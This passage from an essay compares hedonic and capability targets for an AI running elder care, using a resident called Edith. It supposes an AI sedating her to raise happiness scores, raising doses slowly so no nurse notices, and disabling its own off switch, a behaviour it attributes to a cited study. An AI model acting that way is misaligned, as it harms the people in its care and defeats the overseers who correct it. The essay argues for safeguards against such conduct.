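Suppose the AI only makes suggestions about Edith's care, a nurse reviews each one, and Edith can refuse. The four rules then differ mainly in what the AI suggests first. If the AI controls the pharmacy and nobody checks its orders, it could harm her under any of them. One might conclude that the owners should worry less about the target and more about how hard the AI pursues it, who can correct it, and whether residents can opt out. Many failures of both happiness and capability targets do come from maximizing, and both of the 2026 proposals rely heavily on the user's freedom to choose.

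But people can correct an AI only if they notice that something is wrong, and the target affects what they see. Under a hedonic target, a heavily sedated Edith scores 9 in the records and doesn't complain, so the owners have no reason to look more closely. They would have one if the AI had to report her capability score, which is 2.

The target also affects whether people will use an exit. If the AI's target is happiness, it scores higher when Edith stops wanting to leave the scheme, provided she is content. An AI that promotes capabilities can count her ability to leave as one of her options, which gives it a reason to keep that option open. But Heitzig and Potham found that even an AI designed to increase human power may disable its own off switch, so the owners have to protect the exits separately whichever target they choose.

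Pursuing a bad target gently may only delay the result. If an AI raises Edith's dose by 2% a month, no single increase would alarm a nurse, but the dose doubles in about three years. Imperfect maximization doesn't help much either when a terrible plan scores far above every sensible one.

People also can't opt out of some decisions. Edith can refuse a pill, but she can't have her own staff rota or minibus budget. When the AI chooses between a lift for 30 residents and new mealtimes for 100, the weights in the target determine who loses, and those residents have to live with the decision. Nearly everything a government would want such a system to do involves decisions of this kind.

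The safeguards already protect some capabilities, namely being able to refuse a pill, overrule a machine and leave a scheme. Owners who insist on them whichever target they choose have therefore adopted a short list of capability minimums. A hedonist can accept that list without changing her theory of welfare, because the AI may be wrong about what makes people happy.
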